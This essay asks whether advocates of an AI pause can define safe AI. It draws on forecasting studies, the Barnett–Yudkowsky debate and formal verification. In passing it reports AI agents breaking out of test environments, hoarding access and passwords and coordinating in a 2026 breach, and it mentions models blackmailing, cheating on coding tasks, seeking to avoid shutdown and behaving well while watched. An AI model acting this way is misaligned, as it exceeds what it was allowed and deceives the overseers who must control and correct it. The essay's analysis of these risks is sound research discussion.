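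This reasoning depends on the next models sharing the faults of present ones, and on safeguards not improving fast enough to contain them. OpenAI offers some support for this, reporting that reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, has become more complex as models have become more capable. A decade ago, a well-known game-playing agent kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race, whereas agents in 2026 broke into another company. But OpenAI also traces part of the problem to particular features of training, which had rewarded some of this probing for shortcuts, and developers can change how they train models.

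The results since July are inconclusive. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score suggests that developers can correct the fault, but GPT-6.1 Astra's failure a few weeks later suggests that the correction may not last from one model to the next. The risk also depends on how much damage a model does when it misbehaves, as well as how often it misbehaves. If a new model breaks its limits a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times greater.

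To justify pausing the next, somewhat more capable model, an advocate has to assume only that similar methods will produce similar faults. The 2025 Statement's prohibition on superintelligence requires more extrapolation, from a damaging break-in to a system unlike any that exists, and recent incidents alone are weak evidence about such a system.

For such systems, advocates rely more on a structural argument about capable agents in general. Philosophers call its central idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same things. It can be set out like this:

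1. Developers are trying to build systems that pursue goals through long and difficult tasks.
2. For most such goals, it helps to have more access, money and computing power, and to avoid being switched off.
3. So a sufficiently capable system will tend to seek these things, even against people's wishes, unless its goals include respecting the limits people set.
4. Nobody can yet reliably give a system such goals, or check that it has them.
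5. So a sufficiently capable system built with present methods is likely to be unsafe.

This argument doesn't depend on an example of superintelligence. It starts from a rule, as Chisholm's methodist does, and has the weakness he saw in methodism, which is that a very broad rule may not fit particular cases. For example, a system whose only goal is to summarise a document by noon gains little from extra computing power. The argument assumes that future systems will have goals open-ended enough to make such power worth seeking, and that they will pursue those goals consistently. It also assumes that training which makes systems more capable won't also make them respect limits.

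The July incident is mixed evidence for the structural argument. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working out how to finish their own tasks and began gathering access, passwords and information that might be useful to the whole group, which closely matches what the argument predicts. But the company also found that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in the way of one another's work and adopted goals from messages that other agents had left. The argument describes systems that pursue a goal consistently, and these agents did serious harm without doing so. The incident is therefore better evidence that such systems are dangerous than that the argument correctly explains why.

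Extrapolation and the structural argument both give a reason to expect that future systems will fail a necessary condition for safety. Neither depends on a definition of "safe", so a critic can't rebut them by asking for one. The critic would have to show that the evidence doesn't support the predictions.

Some advocates prefer a weaker claim, that nobody has shown future systems to be safe. They then don't have to predict a failure, just as a city can keep traffic off an uninspected bridge without first finding a crack. But the city can say what the inspection involves. Advocates who make this claim likewise need to give some account of what would show that a system is safe, so they still have to state an exit condition.

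### Agreeing on danger signs in advance

People find it easier to agree on failures than on a definition of safety, so some who worry about AI propose listing failures in advance. They would ask leading researchers which properties an AI system would have to show before the researchers would agree to a complete halt in AI development. Opponents of a pause would have to answer too. One supporter of the idea expected many opponents to reply that no property would persuade them, and thought the public ought to hear that.

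The events of 2026 suggest some signs that a system is unsafe, such as breaking into systems outside its assigned task, hiding or misreporting its actions, and secretly coordinating with agents that are supposed to work alone. A list of such signs would give a pause a trigger, the finding or event that starts it, but not an exit condition, because a model that shows none of them might have others that nobody listed, or might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

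Even people who like the idea worry that companies might treat the list as permission to carry on at full speed until a sign appears, and that the signs might be too vague for anyone to agree that one had appeared. A worse problem is that people can miss an obvious sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face. One OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not grasp what those signs meant. A list would have helped only if someone had been watching for the signs on it and had the authority to stop the tests.

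The companies already use related lists. These set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must show further safeguards before continuing. Crossing a threshold shows that a model could do a certain kind of harm if it misbehaved or somebody misused it, not that it is unsafe in every use. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and it is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI has presented its flagship models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol") reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests, and put the model on sale.

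## Can warnings about AI be tested if no one says what would withdraw them?

Advocates of a pause rarely say what would end it, and critics who make the testability argument infer that no evidence would make them withdraw their warning. The fullest published version of this charge is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay for the AI company Mechanize that criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very unlike human ones, and that once it is more powerful than people it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the book contains no theory that data could refute.

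### The charge and a reply

Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, so that people can check it in time. They call a theory that predicts only what superintelligence will do "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable.

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead a model to behave well. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's good behavior could be doubted in this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison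 everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. People eat the cookies because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people. The essay makes another complaint that is harder to answer, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or predict that such capable ones would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

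The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, including cases of Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues object that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better.

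*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., gives an example of AI behavior that is harder to call human. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. adds that humanlike drives would be little comfort, since aligning AI might then be no easier than keeping the Germans from endorsing Nazism. S.K. also argues that the absence of takeover plots is unsurprising, because no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

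Barnett and colleagues do discuss the theoretical arguments, although one reader objected that they insist on empirical evidence alone. They demand that a theory have some evidence behind it, which seems reasonable when its proponents are so confident.

### How to test a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, one black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white. But if someone says an AI system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, neither outcome would contradict them.

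People can check some probabilities against records. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could redo his sums. Nobody has records of past superintelligences, so people can't check an estimate of p(doom) this way. They can still ask whether the estimate changes by the right amount when new evidence comes in.

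Bayes' rule gives how much a test result should change a credence (a degree of belief). For example, someone might have a 30% credence that a system is dangerous, and give it a test that dangerous systems fail 90% of the time and safe ones 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would be dangerous, and 270 of those would fail. Of the 700 safe ones, 420 would fail. Dangerous systems would therefore make up 270 of the 690 failures, or about 39%, so a failure should raise the credence to 39%. Only 30 of the 310 systems that pass would be dangerous, so a pass should lower it to about 10%.

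Now suppose that 95% of the dangerous systems and 99% of the safe ones pass. Of the 978 systems that pass, 285 would be dangerous, so a pass would leave the credence that a system is dangerous at 29%.

| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Credence after a failure | Credence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 10% | 40% | 39% | 10% |
| Easy test | 95% | 99% | 68% | 29% |

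In both rows, the credences after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the original 30%. The average always equals the starting credence, so an advocate who counts misbehaviour in a test as evidence of danger must count good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety.

An advocate can treat a pass as weak evidence and a failure as strong evidence only if they expected a pass. A pass is the expected result in the easy test, where only 22 systems in 1,000 fail. But an advocate who predicted that a model would probably misbehave can't dismiss the result when it behaves well.

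All of these percentages are invented, and real ones would be guesses too. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, so a single probability may be the wrong tool. It gives the example of a die when you know only that at least one side has a star and at most four do. You can be one-sixth confident of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four-sixths. This kind of ignorance makes the starting estimate doubtful, but people should still revise it in light of evidence. Someone who can only place the danger between 1% and 60% should lower that range to between about 0.25% and 27% after a pass on the hard test.

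### When good behaviour proves little

The inference that good behaviour proves little is sound if dangerous systems would pass a test nearly as often as safe ones. They might do so because they recognise that they are being tested, or because, as S.K. argues, rebellion would not yet benefit them.

But many passes on the easy test could add up to strong evidence if each were independent of the others. Ten would bring the credence down from 30% to 22%, a hundred would bring it below 1%, and the millions of daily conversations that Barnett and colleagues mention would be overwhelming evidence. The passes are not independent if a model behaves well for a reason that applies to all of them. A model that is waiting until it can win will behave well in the millionth conversation for the same reason as in the first, so the later conversations add almost no evidence.

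The inference becomes an evasion when the advocate never offers anything else. If good behaviour can't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, the advocate needs to name something else that would.

S.K.'s own explanation suggests one possible test. If models behave well because misconduct would gain them nothing, they should behave worse as misconduct starts to benefit them. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time in a middle range where, like Microsoft, it would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. A model in that range could sometimes get away with misconduct. If capable models kept passing up such chances when they had no reason to think they were being tested, people who share S.K.'s view should become much less worried.

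Yudkowsky and Soares would probably resist this, since they hold that what engineers learn from weaker AI must work on the first try with a superintelligence. That is a reason to give less weight to good behaviour by AI in the middle range. To give it no weight, they would have to claim that a system that will later turn on people is exactly as likely to behave well beforehand as one that won't. If that were true, we could only tell the two apart by understanding what goes on inside the model.

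### What would move the worried

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them, and a wider search found the others. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields.

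The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so complete that, for example, the population stays below a million for at least a million years. The median worried participant initially put the probability at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and one-to-one calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

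The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Nearly all of these were due to be settled by 2030. The organisers chose a few dozen from about 250 ideas. For each one, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. The table shows some of the median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, worried group | Catastrophe if it happens, worried group | Chance of it, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
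|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the worried side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever the input, and theory explains why | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
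| Evaluators find that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

The worried participants named observations that would change their minds, and going from 25% to 2% comes close to withdrawing the warning. They were not necessarily advocates of a pause, but many advocates reason as they do.

A critic can fairly object that the worried side would pick the experts who decide whether alignment is solved, and that nobody specified what those experts would need to see. The most informative question for either group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. But the question only identifies whom participants would believe, not what evidence would matter.

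The language model that never describes violence is a better answer, because it gives people something to look for. Several worried participants said they cared less about violence than about the "robust theoretical reasoning" the question required, and one thought it would take very advanced interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. A model can't fake that kind of evidence just by behaving well.

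The participant whom the report calls Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and gave a 31.5% chance that METR or a similar group would find the abilities in the table's last row by the end of 2030. Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5% if that happened and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 22.9%, as Bayes' rule requires. Yael's warning is therefore testable, but more than seven years without such a finding would lower the estimate by only three and a half points.

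This was also the best question the project found for bringing the two groups together, but it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. A positive finding would not make the median worried participant more alarmed. Some thought it would mean that danger was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that its researchers had hoped for better cruxes, but that people would probably disagree less already if one question could settle so large a disagreement.

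The figures are also rough. In a quick forecast, the worried group's median estimate after a series of AI incidents with rising death tolls was 37%. In a longer exercise on the same theme it was 17%, lower than where they started. Such swings are unsurprising with eleven people in a group, and the table is better evidence of what matters to each side than of exact numbers.

This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside the AI debate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which asked scholars about adversarial collaborations in general, found that roughly 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

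### Predictions that have come due

An earlier tournament by the same institute, in 2022, collected forecasts from 169 people, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

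This somewhat favours the worried side, because the AI experts in that tournament also gave a higher chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 (3%, against the superforecasters' 0.38%). But across all the resolved questions, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk. On climate technology, the experts overestimated progress more than the superforecasters did.

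Correct forecasts of AI's abilities also do little to settle the dispute with Barnett and colleagues. People who warned of fast progress and independent agents were right, unlike those who thought AI would stall or remain a simple tool. But many optimists expected the same progress and doubt that it will end in disaster. Testing the warning against their view requires a prediction on which the two sides differ, and forecasts of how AI will behave are more useful for this than forecasts of benchmark results.

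The evidence from AI behaviour is mixed. The friendliness of chatbots counts against the view that capable models would be openly hostile, but a critic who calls this a failed prediction has to show that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted otherwise. Barnett and colleagues allow that the earlier claims may have been vague, which is a different fault from being wrong. The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits the predictions about capable agents made by those worried about AI.

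Time passing without a catastrophe is also evidence. Suppose that in 2023 someone put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over the years. After three years without one, they should lower their estimate to about 19.4%. The Internet Governance Project's remark that humans are still around is therefore a strong point against anyone who expected extinction by 2026, but a very weak one against everybody else.

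Some estimates have moved much further. During the adversarial collaboration, six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. One participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had begun to take the danger seriously, which made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Three of the six gave reasons of this sort, saying that policymakers had responded to GPT-4 better than expected.

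Updates like these show that people who are worried about AI respond to evidence, but they don't help in deciding when to end a pause. The worried group's estimate would fall to 9% if governments enforced a pause of six months or more. If the risk fell because of the pause, it would make no sense to cite that fall as a reason to end the pause.

### Which omission damages credibility

Yael's forecast shows that evidence can count against a warning about AI even if no one has said what would end a pause. Yael named evidence that would lower the estimate, but that evidence is not a definition of safe AI or a condition for resuming training.

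If advocates of a pause can't say what safe AI would look like, whoever has to end the pause will have trouble deciding when to end it. But that is no reason to doubt that the advocates have noticed a real danger.

It is much worse for an advocate to hold a view that no evidence would change. If an advocate would give the same warning whatever the world were like, other people learn nothing about the world from hearing it. The warning might still be true, but they would have to find that out some other way.

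Advocates needn't foresee in detail what evidence would change their minds. The participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 may well not have predicted that a chatbot's release would lead them to do so. A record of changing one's mind for good reasons has some value even without a list of such evidence written beforehand, although outsiders can check a list more easily. More confident advocates should be able to say more about what would change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 30% already accepts that the danger is probably absent, but someone who says everyone will die should be able to describe many things that would surprise them.

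### The same test for optimists

Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration pass this test. If an AI were found to have swung a democratic election on its own initiative, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to between 1% and 1.5%. Scott Aaronson's remark about one major tragedy caused by a generative model also passes.

Other sceptics give probabilities so low that evidence could hardly change them. The participant the report calls Claire put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. To raise that to even 1%, Claire would need evidence ten million times more likely to appear if AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it weren't. Hardly any observation short of the catastrophe itself could be that strong.

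The sceptics' view would also take a long time to test. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement is about timing, and the absence of such harm by 2030 would fit both views fairly well.

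Barnett and colleagues' theory of human drives is also hard to test. People have committed almost every kind of harm, so they could probably describe any harmful act by an AI as human. Their claim that developers can make AI safe by finding and patching faults is much easier to test. They support it with the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and it would count against the claim if the same faults kept returning in more capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble staying within scope may be one such recurrence. Barnett and colleagues don't say how many recurrences, or how serious, would persuade them that patching had stopped working.

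## Definitions of safe AI and the limits of proof

Researchers have made several attempts to define safe AI, which critics overlook when they say that nobody can. Some researchers focus on a system's goals, while others focus more on whether people stay in control of it or how society turns out once it exists. The strictest standard is a mathematical proof of safety. The choice of definition matters for a pause because the same system can be safe under one and dangerous under another.

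### Trying to do what people want

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a narrow and now widespread definition under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He calls this intent alignment and treats it as one part of making AI go well, separate from how reliable or well informed the system is.

An AI doctor that tries to heal people but misreads their scans is aligned in this sense. So is an AI that helps a poisoner because the poisoner is its user, yet neither seems safe. A chess program that always plays to win isn't aligned with a father who wants to lose to his daughter, but it endangers nobody.

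Christiano left competence out of his definition because he thought the problem of motives was more urgent and would need different techniques. Other researchers replied that an AI might change what people want, for example with persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, and that this problem is urgent too.

Intent alignment would be hard to use as a condition for ending a pause, because nobody can yet observe what a model is trying to do, and good behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise, since both "trying" and "what the person wants" need clarifying.

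### Staying in control

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success and failure at aligning superintelligent agents. Carlsmith counts an AI as rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown. Humans fail if rogue AIs gain so much power that humans lose control of the world, and perhaps their lives. They succeed if they avoid that outcome, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to deliver their main benefits, such as cures for diseases.

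This standard is deliberately weaker than some others. The solution doesn't have to work for still more powerful AIs or last forever, and the AIs don't have to share every human value. Carlsmith hopes that safe superintelligent assistants would help people with the remaining problems.

His definition also leaves out harmful uses of obedient AI. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to conquer a neighbouring country hasn't gone rogue, but it isn't safe for the neighbours. Nor does one company's solution protect anyone from a rogue AI that another company has already released. A world that never builds superintelligent agents, by contrast, may be perfectly safe from them without having solved the problem. Carlsmith would say that such a world had avoided the problem. If it also went without the benefits, he would call the outcome a "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept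 if necessary. A successful pause would be a costly non-failure for as long as it lasted.

Solving the problem in his sense requires building superintelligence, which a pause would forbid. So the authorities couldn't wait for a solution before lifting the pause. They would first need evidence that people could build superintelligence without losing control of it.

### Staying alive

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, sets a much lower standard than the mathematical explanation that Aaronson expected Yudkowsky's camp to require. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one major engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided the task stopped anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. But he doubts that anyone can meet even this standard with present methods, and he lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning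 AI as capable as people in all areas, to be lethal.

A system with a 40% chance of killing two billion people would meet this definition of safe AI, although nobody would call it safe. The definition also excludes a harmless program that translates menus, because it can't carry out any decisive task.

Yudkowsky's threshold makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death. If a pause holds and nobody is racing, people can wait for much better odds. His figure is therefore closer to what he would settle for without a pause than to a condition for ending one that works.

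### Good outcomes for society

The 2023 letter defines safety by what happens to society, requiring that powerful AI have positive effects and manageable risks. The Indian Express does the same when it defines alignment as doing what is best for humans. Such definitions can cover misuse and the concentration of power. Under them, a perfectly obedient AI that let one government watch every citizen would not be safe.

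Definitions based on a system's overall effects may also rule out systems that most people would call safe. A program that does accounts flawlessly could put so many accountants out of work that its overall effect was bad. And a system that is waiting for a chance to seize power counts as safe if the definition covers only its effects so far. If the definition also covers future effects, somebody has to predict them.

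An AI system's effects on society depend on laws and on who owns it, so the same model could be safe in one country and unsafe in another. A pause that lasted until the effects of AI were sure to be good would have to wait for political reform as well as research. That may be reasonable for someone whose main worry is concentrated power. But no laboratory could meet this condition by itself, and advocates who want it should state it explicitly.

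### Guaranteed safe AI

People who call for "provably safe" AI often don't explain what would be proved, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues do in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none is left. They note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

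This approach needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that other people can check. The certificate can prove that a failure will never happen or put an upper limit on its probability.

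Suppose an AI has to write a program to control a water tank that holds 100 litres. A proof that the program is safe might go like this:

1. In the world model, an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute, people draw out some water or none, and nothing else changes the level. The gauge is accurate.
2. The specification is that the tank never overflows.
3. The AI proposes a program that reads the gauge once a minute. It opens the valve for the next minute if the level is 90 litres or less, and otherwise keeps it shut.
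4. The verifier considers both cases. From 90 litres or less, the level can't rise above 95 within the minute. From above 90 litres, it can't rise at all.
5. So a tank that starts with 95 litres or less will never hold more than 95, and it will never overflow.

The proof covers every pattern of use over any number of years, which no amount of testing could do. Checking the proof also doesn't require knowing how the AI came up with the program.

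Now suppose a fault makes the gauge read 10 litres too low. When the tank is full, the gauge reads 90, so the program opens the valve and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank with an accurate gauge.

The specification can be wrong too. A program that never opens the valve meets it but leaves everyone without water. Somebody could add a requirement that the tank never run dry, but a tank full of dirty water would still pass.

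It is much harder to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that easily measured substitutes for harm may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for them. Because of this tendency, known as Goodhart's law, more capable systems need more accurate specifications.

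A safety specification is itself a definition of "safe", so anyone who wants proof of safety before a pause ends still has to give the definition that critics demand. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to include the level of risk that society will accept, ideally chosen by public deliberation.

### How far to trust the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model by giving them a probability. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

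Suppose the model of the tank has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof guarantees only about a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. The tank may well do better than that, because a wrong model won't always lead to an overflow, but the proof can't show it. With a one-in-a-billion chance per minute, the guarantee would be about 99.95%. People have to watch real tanks to find out which figure is right, because no proof can establish it.

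The paper also suggests approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. With the one-in-a-million figure, the guarantee for a single day is about 99.86%. But over 365 such days it falls back to 59%, unless the daily check can reveal that the world model has gone wrong.

Some people object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against it. But the AI would only need to model the parts of the world relevant to one successful plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm.

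People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests assuming that a person could do anything within some range, and requiring the proof to hold for everything in that range. But if the range includes everything people actually do, almost no advice could be proved safe, since somebody could find a way to misuse it.

The method looks much more promising for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Both would make the world safer even if nobody ever proved anything about a superintelligence.

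### What researchers have proved so far

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists *Guaranteed safety by design* as a research area but acknowledges that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". By then the British research agency ARIA was spending £59 million on a programme of this kind. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the programme's projects, one on AI that coordinates electric cars and heat pumps on the power grid, the other on AI that handles business processes. Both domains are far narrower than the world a general assistant works in.

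ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose method, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In May 2026 the agency shifted its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity in response to the rapid advance of frontier AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let fleets of AI agents produce mathematically verified software much faster. This may be a good use of the money, but it does not bring a proof about a general AI system any closer in the short run.

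AI has already made it much faster to prove things about ordinary software. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption code in Signal, a private messaging app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of formal proof to check the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to check that the compiled program behaves as specified. They flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. By comparison, an earlier proof about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, took six years.

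UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project took four weeks and covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. When the researchers tried the method on older versions of Signal, it found the known flaws, which is good evidence that it works on this sort of code. But even a proof about the whole app wouldn't stop a user from adding the wrong person to a group chat.

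Results for AI agents themselves are much weaker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models. Software that translates ordinary instructions into formal specifications usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof based on those specifications can give false assurance. Monitoring an agent while it works is the only method in commercial use, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps at a time. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete its task safely.

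Some researchers hope to have AI learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents whose learned models people could analyse formally and keep correcting. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that somebody would still have to check the learned model against reality. The gauge in the tank example has the same problem, but a learned model of society would depend on far more measurements.

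*AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make formal verification practical for much of the infrastructure on which AI runs, but accepts that verification can't eliminate every risk. This seems a sensible middle position.

### Why no program can check every program

A different objection is that proof of safety is impossible in principle. It goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

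Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this result to harm. A journal published their paper in 2021. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that runs it in isolation and does something harmful if it ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if the original program stops, and not otherwise.
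4. So anyone could find out whether the original stops by running the harm checker on the new program.
5. Turing proved that no checker can find this out for every program, so no harm checker can be right about every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, since it could run any program. They also appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and some don't. They state the theorem for any property of a program, which is too broad, because anyone can check whether a program is more than a thousand lines long. A later paper, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), argues that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained.

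Even if the argument is sound, it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about a single program, as the verifier did for the tank. It is also possible to build a cautious checker that approves a program only if it has a proof that the program is safe. Such a checker will refuse some harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues count a superintelligence as containable only if people can block it when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A regulator could give up the second condition and still keep people safe.

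Programmers can write programs that a cautious checker can approve. Engineers already work this way. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of a computer architecture's security properties. The researchers did this work at the design stage because a flaw in the architecture would appear in every chip based on it and would probably be impossible to fix later.

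Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that restricted programs would be useless for containing superintelligence, which would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But a general language doesn't prevent proof. DeepMind proved its result about Signal for an ordinary processor, which can run any kind of program. Taking input from the whole world does raise the familiar problem of building a good enough world model, but Turing's theorem doesn't make that problem harder.

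### Systems that people train instead of designing

The main obstacle to proving a neural network safe is that nobody designed its weights. The people who designed Signal's encryption know what each part is for and can build a proof along the same lines, but training produces billions of numbers with no such plan. Turing's theorem is a lesser obstacle here too. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text, and a developer can limit how many fragments it produces, so it will certainly stop.

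Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, usually that every input of a certain kind leads to an output of a certain kind. But nobody knows how to express "this model will never deceive its users" as a property of the model's inputs and outputs, let alone prove it for a frontier model.

One way round this is to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some abilities would be lost. For example, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket, but can't write down how she recognises her mother. The abilities that make frontier models useful may mostly be ones that, like recognising a face, people can't write down.

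Another way is to verify the network's outputs before they take effect, without proving anything about the network itself. This works well for mathematical proofs, which a short program can check, but less well for business plans, because the verifier would need a specification of what makes a business plan harmless.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control AI that is more intelligent than they are. In one argument, he imagines giving an obedient AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it is out of control. This shows that no agent can follow every conceivable order, but that is also true of soldiers, and armies still control them fairly well.

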